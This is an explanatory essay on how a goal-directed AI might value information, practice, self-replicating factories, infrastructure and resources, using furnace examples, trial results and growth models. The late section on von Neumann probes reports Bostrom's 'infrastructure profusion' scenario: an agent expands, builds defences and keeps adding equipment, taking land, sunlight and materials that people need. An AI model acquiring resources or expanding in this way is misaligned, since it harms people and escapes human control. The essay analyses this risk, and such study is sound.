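Suppose the plant has a design for a new furnace that will make 1,400 units a day if the conduction model holds at working temperature and 800 if it doesn't. The existing furnace makes 1,000. The AI gives the model a 0.3 probability of holding and wants to make as many units as possible on average.

Without any further information, building the new furnace gives an average of

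0.3 × 1,400 + 0.7 × 800 = 980 units a day,

so the AI should keep the old one. Now suppose it can first run a test that always gives the right answer. If the model holds, it will build the new furnace and make 1,400 units. Otherwise it will keep the old furnace and make 1,000. The average becomes

0.3 × 1,400 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 1,120 units a day.

The test is therefore worth 120 units a day, before subtracting the resources it uses. This calculation uses the standard measure of the value of information, which Bostrom gives in a footnote to his 2012 paper. The measure is the expected value of the best decisions made with the information minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it.

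| Probability that the model holds | Average if the AI builds without a test | Best average without a test | Average with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 830 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,120 | 120 |
| 0.33 (one third) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,133 | 133 |
| 0.50 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 1,370 | 1,370 | 1,380 | 10 |

The AI is most uncertain about the physics at a probability of 0.5, but the test is most useful at a probability of one third, where the AI would be indifferent between the two furnaces without it. An agent that seeks knowledge only because it is useful should care more about uncertainty over what to do than about uncertainty over which theory is true.

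Real tests make mistakes. If the test gave the right answer only 80% of the time, whichever model was true, it would be worth 68 units a day. At 53% accuracy it would be worth nothing, because even a favourable result would raise the probability of the conduction model only from 0.3 to about 0.326. That is still below one third, so the AI would keep the old furnace whatever the result.

Even perfectly accurate information has no value for a decision it cannot change. If the new furnace made at least 1,050 units under either model, the AI should build it without testing which model was right. The test would also have no value for this decision if the plant's owner had forbidden any change of furnace. It might still help with other decisions, such as how to insulate the pipes. Because it can be hard to know in advance which facts will be useful, an agent that expects to make many designs over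 a long period has some reason to learn physics in general.

In this calculation, information never has a negative value, because the agent can always ignore it. Bostrom notes that this depends on assumptions that are often false, including that knowledge has no value for its own sake and that other agents can't see what the agent knows. For example, if a supplier could see that the AI had just learned the new furnace would work, it might raise the price, and the AI might have been better off not knowing.

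The AI also has to count the production lost while getting the information. If the test shut down the plant for 20 days, the plant would lose 20,000 units of production, and at a gain of 120 units a day, the AI would need about 167 days of later production to recover them. An AI that expected the plant to close in three months should skip the test, even though it would learn something true and relevant.

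Bostrom discusses information under cognitive enhancement rather than technology. Whether knowledge of physics belongs under cognitive enhancement is a separate question from how valuable it is.

### Getting better through practice

If the test goes well and the plant builds the new furnace, the operators will probably ruin some batches while they get used to it. Suppose the plant makes only 700 units a day for the first 30 days and 1,400 after that. In those 30 days it makes 9,000 fewer units than it would have with the old furnace, and it needs about another 23 days to make up the difference. An AI with a two-month deadline would gain very little from the change, and one with a six-week deadline would end up with fewer units.

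The usual way to describe gains from practice is an experience curve, which plots the cost of making something against the total number made so far. Wright's law says that this curve follows a power law. If the first unit costs *c*₁, the cost after *z* units is

*c*(*z*) = *c*₁ × *z*^(−α).

Each time cumulative output doubles, the cost falls by the same proportion, 1 − 2^(−α), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. If α is about 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. The second unit then costs 80% as much as the first, the fourth 64%, and the thousandth about 11%, since a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings.

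The gains come quickly at first because the early doublings need little production. A plant that has made the same product at a steady rate for ten years needs another ten years to double its cumulative output. With a 20% learning rate, its next year of production would cut costs by only about 3%. An AI that takes over a mature process therefore has much less to gain from practice than one starting a new process.

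The law is named after Wright, who noticed the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions the Ford Model T as another product whose costs followed the law quite well for a period. It also gives the usual explanation for the curve, which is that cumulative output measures experience, and a firm with more experience improves its methods, which cuts costs.

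But the curve by itself doesn't show that experience caused the savings. Falling costs could instead lead firms to cut prices, which would bring in more customers and increase output. Costs and output could also follow separate trends. Suppose that every three years, cumulative output of a product doubles and discoveries in other industries cut its cost by 20%. The cost would fit Wright's law perfectly, with a learning rate of 20%, even if the product's makers had learned nothing from making it.

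Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law follows whenever cumulative output grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially. If cumulative output is proportional to *e*^(*gt*) and cost to *e*^(−*mt*), then cost is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −*m*/*g*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that cumulative output tends to follow a fairly smooth exponential, because adding up production over many years evens out fluctuations. This makes it hard to distinguish Wright's law from a fall in cost that depends only on time. The two would be easier to tell apart if production varied widely for reasons unrelated to cost, as it might under wartime orders.

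An AI deciding when to build would care whether costs are falling because of manufacturing experience or because of discoveries elsewhere. Suppose manufacturers have made 100 furnaces of a new type, which now cost $1 million each. If experience is lowering the cost and the learning rate is 20%, ordering another 100 would bring the price down to about $800,000, so an AI that expects to need thousands has reason to start early. If discoveries elsewhere are lowering the price, the AI could get the same saving by waiting, and ordering early would only cost it money.

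### Whether AI advice can replace practice

Practice is slow, so good advice that replaced some of it would be very valuable. Language models have been trained on many laboratory procedures, but the evidence is mixed on whether they can help people with no experience carry out those procedures.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models, which were the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five practical biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They knew the aim of each task but received no written procedure, and the judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

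Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes in either group, the trial couldn't rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

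The rest of their results look a little better for the models. The group with language models had got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean the models made success less likely.

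In a commentary published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers says the result surprised most domain experts and skilled forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. He also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world, since participants may take a long time to learn to use the models well.

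Novices do gain a lot from AI on work they can do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. Tacit knowledge may explain the difference. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentoring and depend on muscle and sensory memory. Consistent with this view, both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single language model.

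But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a choice of materials that required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual work could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 21%.

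Even so, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so practical skill is still an obstacle. The 29 may also have been more capable than the others to begin with, in which case 41% would be too optimistic for a typical novice with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, but their work is a reanalysis of the 2025 trial. Measuring how much better novices do with the newer models would require a new laboratory trial.

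Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that people use "tacit knowledge" as an umbrella term for anything an experiment requires, and then rely on it too heavily as an obstacle. The trial partly supports their objection. Its planners expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of the group with language models managed it without one.

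Getting help with a task is also different from learning to do it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, ran a randomized trial with 2,379 university students. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. The trial covered ordinary coursework, so it provides little direct evidence about laboratories, but an AI that needs people to become skilled shouldn't assume that answering their questions will be enough.

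### AI systems that run physical experiments

An AI that controls laboratory equipment can run experiments without having to teach a novice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle of a self-driving laboratory. The system represents what it knows, chooses the next experiment, translates that choice into machine instructions, and has the machines carry them out. It then uses the results to choose again. A wrong command in such a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people, whereas a false sentence from a language model may only mislead a reader.

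OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to reduce the cost of making proteins outside living cells. According to R&D World, GPT-5 analysed the data and proposed experiments, while machines handled the liquids and took the measurements. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and took three rounds to beat the best previous result. It cut the production cost of one standard test protein by 40%, to $422 per gram.

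The result is prescriptive knowledge, a better recipe that other laboratories can try. It is the best evidence so far on whether AI can improve a physical process through its own trials, but machines that engineers had already built and tested supplied the physical skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant, and success with one protein doesn't show how well the recipe would work for other proteins.

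A system can find a good recipe for making a material without learning why it works. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) presents SynAgent, a system designed to explain the recipe as well. Its language-model agents grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, wrote down hypotheses about how the process worked, and revised them after each experiment. They tested conditions in which they expected failure as well as success.

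Testing settings that are expected to fail helps an agent find where a process stops working. If every experiment at 670 °C succeeds, the agent still doesn't know whether 600 °C would work just as well. In 18 experiments, SynAgent found that the films began to crystallise abruptly above a certain temperature and grew best between 650 and 690 °C. This propositional knowledge covers only one material, and the exact temperatures might differ on other equipment. But an engineer could use it to rule out some settings in advance, which a list of the best samples alone wouldn't allow.

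Some systems use a statistical model to choose the next experiment. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes one of them, CAMEO, which studies how a material's composition affects its structure and properties. Other systems try to make materials that theory predicts should exist. A-Lab, an automated laboratory for inorganic compounds, made 36 of its 57 targets, according to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026). The 21 failures show that a prediction can be far from a working procedure, though a failure may mean either that the prediction was wrong or that the laboratory hadn't found the right way to make the compound. A newer version of the laboratory works with materials that air would spoil. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), which introduces it, stresses that researchers still have to check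 computed predictions by making and measuring the material.

Another approach is to test designs in a simulator, which is cheaper and faster than testing them physically. This works well if the simulator is accurate, but searching for the best design tends to select designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose an AI simulates 1,000 furnace designs, all of which would actually make 1,000 units a day, and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 units. The highest prediction would typically be about 1,320 units. An AI that trusted this prediction would pay for a new furnace and gain nothing, so even a fairly expensive physical test of the winning design could be worth running first.

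## Infrastructure that turns designs into output

To build furnaces from a design that has passed its physical test, the AI needs electricity, machine tools to cut the parts, steel and heat-resistant brick, cranes and trucks to move everything, and computers to run the work. However good the design is, the AI can add working furnaces only as fast as whichever of these inputs is in shortest supply allows.

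### Equipment that many projects can use

Infrastructure consists of lasting equipment and networks that people build and many later projects use. A plant's electrical substation is infrastructure because it would serve whatever the plant made. A steel mould for one product may last just as long, but it isn't infrastructure because it serves only that product.

A useful test is whether the agent would still want the equipment with a different final goal. If the AI wanted to cure a disease or compute digits of pi instead of making metal units, it would still want the substation. It would probably want the machine tools too, since laboratories and computers also need parts, but it would have no use for the mould.

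To test whether equipment is useful for many goals, we should vary the agent's goal and keep its situation fixed. An AI that already has all the power it can use doesn't want a second substation, whatever its goal. We should also ask whether the agent would use the equipment rather than whether it would like to own it, since an agent with almost any goal would accept a mould it could sell. The answer is a matter of degree, because some equipment suits many goals but not all. It doesn't depend on whether we count a finished substation as a technology or a resource.

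General equipment is also useful to an agent that keeps the same goal but doesn't know exactly what it will need. Suppose an AI will have to make one of ten equally likely products next year. A dedicated production line would make 1,000 units of one product and none of the others, for an average of 100 units. A general workshop that could make 600 units of any of them would average 600. If the AI knew which product it needed, the dedicated line would be better. An agent with a narrow, settled task therefore has less reason to build infrastructure than one with a long and uncertain future.

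How long equipment should last depends on how fast the economy is growing. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with the researcher Damon Binder, discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. Suppose a machine that lasts ten years costs twice as much as one that lasts five, and whatever the agent reinvests doubles every year. If the agent buys the cheaper machine and reinvests the difference, that money will have grown 32-fold by the time the machine wears out, and a replacement will take only a small part of it. Flimsy sheds built by an AI may still count as infrastructure, as long as they outlast any one project.

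### What a plant must make to copy itself

A factory that could build more factories would be about as general as infrastructure can get. The mathematician John von Neumann, the first to work seriously on self-copying machines, imagined one in a "sea" of spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape, picking up parts until it finds each one it needs and joining them until it has built a duplicate. It then copies the tape into the duplicate and switches the new machine on.

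Such a machine depends heavily on the parts it finds. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, gives the example of a robot that could reproduce very easily because it only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The study proposed making the problem harder in stages. A robot would first copy itself from ready-made parts, and then make other useful products from such parts as well. Later it would get only metal bars and sheets, and finally only ore and soil.

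Closure is the share of its own parts that a production system can make for itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper from the same study, distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A plant that makes all its own parts but needs people on Earth to direct it has closure of matter but not of information. To copy itself without help, a plant must also make enough of each part, fast enough. It can't do so if it makes every kind of bearing it uses but only half as many as a copy needs. A fully closed plant could still take in sunlight and ore.

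*Are self-replicating machines feasible* sets the same standard and adds that a self-replicating factory must also make all the tools that make its parts. Those tools have parts that need further tools, but Freitas and Zachary explain that the list of parts ends if making each one requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. If a plant starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires an average of 0.5 new ones, it needs 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, which adds up to 2,000. At 0.9 it needs 10,000, and at 1 the list is infinite. Machine tools help keep this average low because one lathe can make parts for many machines, including other lathes.

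Even a small gap in closure can become important as the number of plants grows. Suppose a 100-tonne plant makes 96% of its own mass, so each copy needs 4 tonnes from outside. If the number of plants doubles every year, one plant becomes 1,024 in ten years, and the 512 copies built in the tenth year need 2,048 tonnes from outside. If outside suppliers can provide only 100 tonnes a year and nobody stockpiles any, the doubling stops in the sixth year, when 32 new copies would need 128 tonnes.

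| Share of its own mass a plant makes | Outside supply per copy | Year when supply first limits growth | Plants after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 6th | 157 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 8th | 428 |
| 100% | None | Never | 1,024 |

Once the supply of imports limits growth, the number of plants increases by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling. Cutting the imports needed for each new plant by three quarters delays this by only two years.

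The NASA study mentions closure of 90–96%, but the figure comes from earlier work on space factories that weren't meant to copy themselves. The remaining 4–10% were "vitamin parts", light but hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The figure therefore doesn't show that anyone had designed a plant that could make 96% of a copy of itself.

The last few per cent are hard to close partly because some elements are rare. The study's lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium but contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. A plant that recovers 93% of each metal needs about 1.6 kg of soil to supply the aluminium for a kilogram of product that is 10% aluminium. If the product is also 0.1% copper, the plant needs about 75 kg of soil to supply the copper.

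Freitas and Gilbreath calculated this ratio of soil to product for whole factories. A factory that used 84 elements in the same proportions as US industry would have to process 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product for full closure. Their own lunar design used 18 elements and needed 45 kg. For both, a ratio of 14 or less was enough for over 90% closure. An agent that wants independent plants may therefore gain more by redesigning them around common materials than by processing soil faster.

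### NASA's two designs for a lunar factory

The 1980 study designed two automated factories for the Moon. The first would copy itself as a complete unit. One part would mine soil and refine it into bars and sheets, and another would turn these into components. A "universal constructor" would then assemble the components into a new factory, or a separate facility would use them to make useful products. In one plan, each factory would build three copies and then switch to production, giving 40 factories after three generations. The reference design included a solar power station covering tens of square kilometres.

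The second factory would grow from a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for its floor, strip-mine the ground around it, and put the waste back to make room for expansion. The seed would spread to 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. It would use about 1.7 megawatts to make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year.

Freitas and Zachary chose 100 tonnes for the seed partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly that much, and partly because some equipment stops shrinking in proportion to the factory. The smallest practical plant for extracting metals with acid weighed about a tonne, and the seed needed two, at 1.25 tonnes each. They describe their numbers as crude estimates meant to show that the idea could work, and the study reports that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

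The seed would take one working year to set up, and the number of factories would then double every working year, reaching 1,024 after 11 working years. But the study allows two calendar years for each working year, so this would take 22 calendar years. The study also states that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in just ten years, but these are working years too, and the figure assumes a faster schedule in which all existing factories work together on each new one. Each new factory could then start helping immediately, so the total would grow about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling, and would reach 12,367 after ten working years instead of 512. This assumes that thousands of factories could share the work on one new factory without getting in each other's way, which seems very optimistic.

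### Starting with a plant that can't copy itself

An agent can begin far from full closure. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first published in 2013) models a lunar industry that starts with about 7.7 tonnes of advanced equipment from Earth. The equipment includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth control remotely.

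This equipment can't reproduce itself, so it builds a cruder second generation of machines, which uses poor alloys and weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work. Later generations improve on it and make more of their own electronics, with targets of 90% in the third generation, then 95%, 99% and finally 100% in the sixth. Metzger and colleagues avoid calling this self-replication, because each generation makes something different from itself and specialised sites supply one another, as they do in industry on Earth.

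In the slower scenario, 12 tonnes landed on the Moon grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing, 41 tonnes from Earth grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment with 100,000 robots.

Metzger and colleagues found that if industry on the Moon never made its own computer chips, the mass launched from Earth would grow exponentially along with the industry, even though chips are very light. Importing chips would avoid the need for the heavy, complex equipment used to make them. Similarly, an AI whose factories made everything except chips would still depend on chipmakers and have reason to trade with them, however many factories it had.

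The results also depend heavily on practical details. If the machines had solar power 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry would end up less than a tenth as large. Commercial 3D printers at the time printed 0.10–0.15 kg an hour, while the main scenarios used a rate of 0.5 kg. A 300 kg printer that prints 0.1 kg an hour and has power 70% of the time takes about six months to print its own weight, before it prints anything for the rest of the plant. The model is a spreadsheet that leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators, so it is better evidence about which quantities matter than about how soon anyone could build such an industry.

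### From one probe to a sphere of infrastructure

A von Neumann probe would have to make everything it needed from whatever it found at its destination. Bostrom points out that an agent would therefore pay only for building and launching the first successful probe. If that probe cost a trillion dollars and its descendants eventually reached a hundred billion stars, the cost would be $10 per star, so he thinks expansion could be worthwhile even for an agent that gained very little from each additional place.

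He expects a "sphere of expanding infrastructure" around the home planet, growing at some fraction of the speed of light. It would stop when the expansion of the universe had carried everything else out of reach. The agent couldn't keep doubling its resources on a fixed schedule, because new material comes only from the surface of the sphere. If the probes travel at a constant speed and matter is spread evenly, the rate at which they reach new material grows with the square of elapsed time. We therefore can't infer much about growth over millions of years from short doubling times on a single planet.

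An agent that cares only about a small region might still expand beyond it. Bostrom argues that it could use distant matter to build defences for that region, or computers to work out how best to arrange it. Even an agent that wanted just 32 paperclips might keep building equipment to check that it had 32. Each further check would help less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

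In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the term "infrastructure profusion" for a failure in which an agent turns much of what it can reach into equipment for some goal, and so prevents people from having a worthwhile future. The goal may have nothing to do with people, and each building may be harmless in itself, but building so many of them takes land, sunlight and materials that people need.

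Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that three billion of their seed factories would cover the Moon, and that a single seed would reach that number after about 32 doublings. They also retell a story by the physicist Freeman Dyson in which a country can buy a machine that grows into a complete set of basic industries. The seller's guarantee holds only if the buyer keeps people out of the construction area while the machine grows.

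Not every agent that builds infrastructure would build it in profusion. An agent that counts its land use as a drawback, or has a better use for the effort, would stop building at some point. Bostrom also notes that expansion may not benefit agents that can't gather resources easily, or latecomers that find others have taken everything within reach.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production as machines build more machines without needing human workers. In *The industrial explosion*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) expect three stages. They think AI will first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the factories and robots would copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, very small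 machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

One reader of the analysis argued that its estimate for the first stage could be much too low if the best workers are many times better than average. But better-directed workers would still be limited by the supply of machines and materials. Another reader questioned using biology as a limit on speed, since evolution needn't have found the fastest possible design. That's fair, but the fastest-growing bacteria feed on nutrients that other organisms have already made, so their speed doesn't show how quickly a machine could turn ore into furnaces.

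The yearly doubling in the second stage has more direct support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and the equipment and buildings each held. He calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots did the work. The economy would double in about a year, or in somewhat less than two years after allowing for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the rate, because they are a small part of total output.

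A simplified example shows why automation makes so much difference to growth. Suppose 100 machines make 110 machines' worth of goods a year, and 10 machines wear out. If people consume four-fifths of the goods, 22 new machines remain, so the total rises to 112. But if there are only enough workers for 100 machines, nobody can run the extra 12. With robot workers, an economy that reinvested all its output could add 110 machines and have 200 running at the end of the year. It could still grow if people consumed part of the output. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half of what it produced would double every 20 months.

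All of this assumes an AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and Binder doesn't think current systems are close to that. If such an AI arrived now, he expects total production would initially take several years to double, because most existing factories make consumer goods and services rather than robots. He also expects prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors compete for machinery.

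Raw materials would probably not stop the growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become several times more expensive without taking up much of the economy. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold, and an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Slow physical steps also lengthen the doubling time without preventing doubling. For example, extra robots can't make concrete set faster, but they can pour more of it at once.

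Some tasks may resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This holds only if those workers can learn the remaining task. If training takes ten years, growth could stall much sooner.

He thinks regulation would delay an industrial explosion rather than prevent it, because the factories could move wherever the rules allowed them. This argument is more convincing for factories than for their rarest inputs. If only a few places can make an essential machine or chip, a government that controls one of them can slow production well beyond its own borders. Tables with 402 industries can also miss such a shortage, because they group a machine that only one company makes with others that are easy to get.

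### Which parts are in short supply now

Robots are still scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and production was doubling every six months. At that rate they would make about 16 million a year by 2030. But Epoch AI warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Production of robotic arms, a much more established product, was about 570,000 a year and had been doubling only every eight years.

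Sudden demand can make production grow faster. In the most comparable historical cases, including mobilisation for the Second World War and drone production after the war in Ukraine began, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. These estimates assume that people still run the factories, so they don't cover robots building robots.

The machines that make robots are a more basic limit. In August 2026, Binder said machine tools were in short supply for a rapid build-out. He also expects electricity generation to grow relatively slowly, taking about four years to double and another two to double again. Power generation is already a large industry, so doubling it takes a great deal of new equipment, whereas robot production can double many times and still be small.

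Computing needs several of these inputs at once. Suppose an AI plans a data centre and can get 50,000 processors, enough memory chips for 40,000 and enough power for 30,000. It can run only 30,000 processors, so ordering more would be a waste. If it builds its own generators, memory becomes the limit at 40,000. An AI may therefore ask for a power station for the same reason it asks for processors, which is to get more computing.

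## Telling better technology from more resources

An AI that runs short of electricity can try to get more or find a way to need less. Either may lead to the same output, but only finding a way to need less is better technology. Bostrom's definition suggests telling the two apart by checking whether output still rises when the inputs are held fixed.

### The fixed-input test

At the metalworking plant, either the better furnace or an extra 25 MWh of electricity a day raises daily output from 1,000 units to 1,250. Only the furnace passes the test, because it raises output that much even when the supply stays at 100 MWh a day. It does this by cutting the electricity used per unit, including what idle furnaces waste, from 0.1 MWh to 0.08 MWh.

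Comparing output per MWh instead can be misleading. Suppose the idle furnaces wasted 20 MWh a day however much electricity the plant had, rather than a fifth of the total. With 125 MWh, the plant would have 105 MWh left for production and would make about 1,312 units, or 10.5 per MWh instead of 10. The AI would be using the same methods, and output would return to 1,000 units at 100 MWh, so the gain would come from running the plant at a larger scale.

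Many plans combine better technology with more resources. If the AI installs the better furnace and also obtains 25 MWh, it makes about 1,562 units. The furnace adds 250 units and the electricity adds 312 if we count the furnace first, but the figures swap if we count the electricity first. We can avoid this problem by measuring each change as a multiple of output, since each multiplies output by 1.25 in either order.

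The test also depends on a complete list of inputs. Suppose a smelter next door starts delivering the metal hot, which saves 0.016 MWh per unit. In accounts that list only electricity, this looks the same as the better furnace. But the plant is now receiving extra heat, and the gain would disappear if the smelter went back to delivering cold metal. Any new method invented to carry hot metal safely would be better technology, but the heat itself is a resource. Similarly, a program that runs faster because it uses more memory passes the test only if we list processor time and leave out memory.

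### What economists find when they hold inputs fixed

Economists apply much the same test to whole countries. In growth accounting, they estimate how much of a rise in output came from extra capital and labour, and attribute the rest to something else. A simple version writes output as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α),

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. For small changes, this gives

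growth of *Y* = growth of *A* + α × growth of *K* + (1 − α) × growth of *L*.

Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour, but they can't measure *A* directly, so they find it by subtraction. Economists call what is left over the residual, or total factor productivity. Statisticians usually set α equal to capital owners' share of income, which is correct if each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and α is 0.3. Capital and labour then account for 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 percentage points of growth, which leaves a residual of 1.4.

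The economist Robert Solow set out this method in 1957, soon after Moses Abramovitz had independently found a large residual. According to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* (Rosenberg and Stern, 2012), the original estimates left more than 85% of the rise in income per person unexplained. This residual may reflect more than technology. Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for "any kind of shift in the production function", and Abramovitz called the residual "a measure of our ignorance".

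According to Abramovitz, the residual contains changes in technology and organisation, but also changes in education and in how hard people work, economies of scale, badly measured capital and plain errors. These other items can make a large difference. If the workers in the example were also becoming better educated, so that labour was really growing by 2% a year, capital and labour would explain 2.3 points and the residual would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, meaning that schooling accounted for half of the apparent technical progress.

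*Explaining total factor productivity* (2021) puts the American residual at about 1.09% a year between 1970 and 2001, which compounds over 31 years to about 40% more output from the same measured inputs. Even if this figure is accurate, we can't tell from it what kind of change occurred or whether it favoured capital or labour.

The residual can also leave technology out. Rosenberg and Stern describe how statisticians record an idea as technical change if it spreads for free, but as an increase in capital if its inventor builds it into a patented machine and sells the machine at a premium.

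Measuring everything in money creates a further problem. Total income is by definition the sum of wages and the return on capital, so *Y* = *wL* + *rK*, where *w* is the wage and *r* is the rate of return. This identity alone implies that the residual equals a weighted average of the growth in *w* and the growth in *r*. Some economists therefore object that the calculation would give a plausible-looking answer even if no such production function existed. An AI that counts megawatt-hours and finished units avoids this problem, but it can still miss an input such as the heat in the metal.

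An unexplained rise in output is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent has found better technology. The evidence would be much stronger if the agent could describe a method and another plant with the same inputs got the same rise by following it.

### Solar panels, purchased machines and finished plants

Omohundro places solar and fusion energy under resource acquisition, although he describes them as new methods for using existing resources, which Bostrom would call better technology. They disagree mostly about which inputs to count.

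Suppose 125 MWh of sunlight falls on the plant's roof each day. Panels that convert 20% of it would supply 25 MWh of electricity, the same amount that failed the test earlier. If we list electricity as the input, the panels only add to it, so they fail too. If we list sunlight as the input, the panels pass, because the same sunlight now yields 25 MWh of electricity instead of none.

Listing sunlight makes more sense here, because the plan doesn't change how much of it falls on the roof. Tracing the inputs back to something the plan leaves unchanged will settle many cases of this kind. Replacing the panels with ones that convert 25% would produce about 31 MWh from the same roof, which is better technology. Putting more of the old panels on a neighbour's roof would be resource acquisition, since the AI would be collecting sunlight it didn't have before.

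The same distinction applies to fusion. A tonne of seawater contains the same amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, whether or not anyone knows how to use it as fuel. Learning how to get energy from it improves technology, whereas building a tenth reactor to a known design or pumping more seawater only adds resources.

A purchased machine is harder to classify because it provides both a method and physical material. A workshop's first lathe is mainly a gain in technology, even if other workshops have had lathes for years, because it lets the workshop cut round parts that it couldn't cut before. The eleventh lathe is a gain in resources, since it only lets the workshop cut more of those parts.

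A machine's price can sometimes be split into what pays for resources and what pays for technology. If the AI buys a furnace for $500,000, of which $300,000 covers materials and labour and $200,000 pays for a patented design, it has spent $200,000 on technology. Once the patent expires, the same furnace might cost $300,000. The AI would then get the same improvement while apparently spending nothing on technology, so we shouldn't judge how much an agent's technology has improved by how much it spent.

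How we classify a finished plant depends on the period we consider. Over a day, the plant is an input to whatever the AI makes in it. If the AI builds a second plant from the same drawings and doubles its output, it has more resources and the same technology. Over several years, the plant is an output, made from steel, labour and electricity. If the AI learns to build an identical plant with half the labour, its construction technology has improved, even though the new plant runs just as the old one did.

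The same reasoning applies to factories that copy themselves. In NASA's plan for the Moon, one seed factory would grow into 1,024 factories. Designing the seed would be an enormous technological achievement, but the other 1,023 factories would use the same methods on more soil and sunlight. An observer who saw only the thousandfold rise in output might credit all of it to continuing technical progress.

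### How each goal can make the other worth pursuing

An agent may pursue the two goals together even when we can tell them apart, because better technology can give it a reason to acquire more resources. Suppose the plant already has 100 MWh a day, and the AI would have to give up the equivalent of 11 finished units for each further MWh. With the present furnace, a MWh makes 10 units, so the AI would lose 1 unit by buying another. With the better furnace, a MWh makes 12.5 units, so it would gain 1.5.

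An AI with a standing order for only 1,000 units a day would instead cut its electricity use to 80 MWh. Better technology and electricity are complements if the furnace makes the AI want more electricity, and substitutes if it makes the AI want less.

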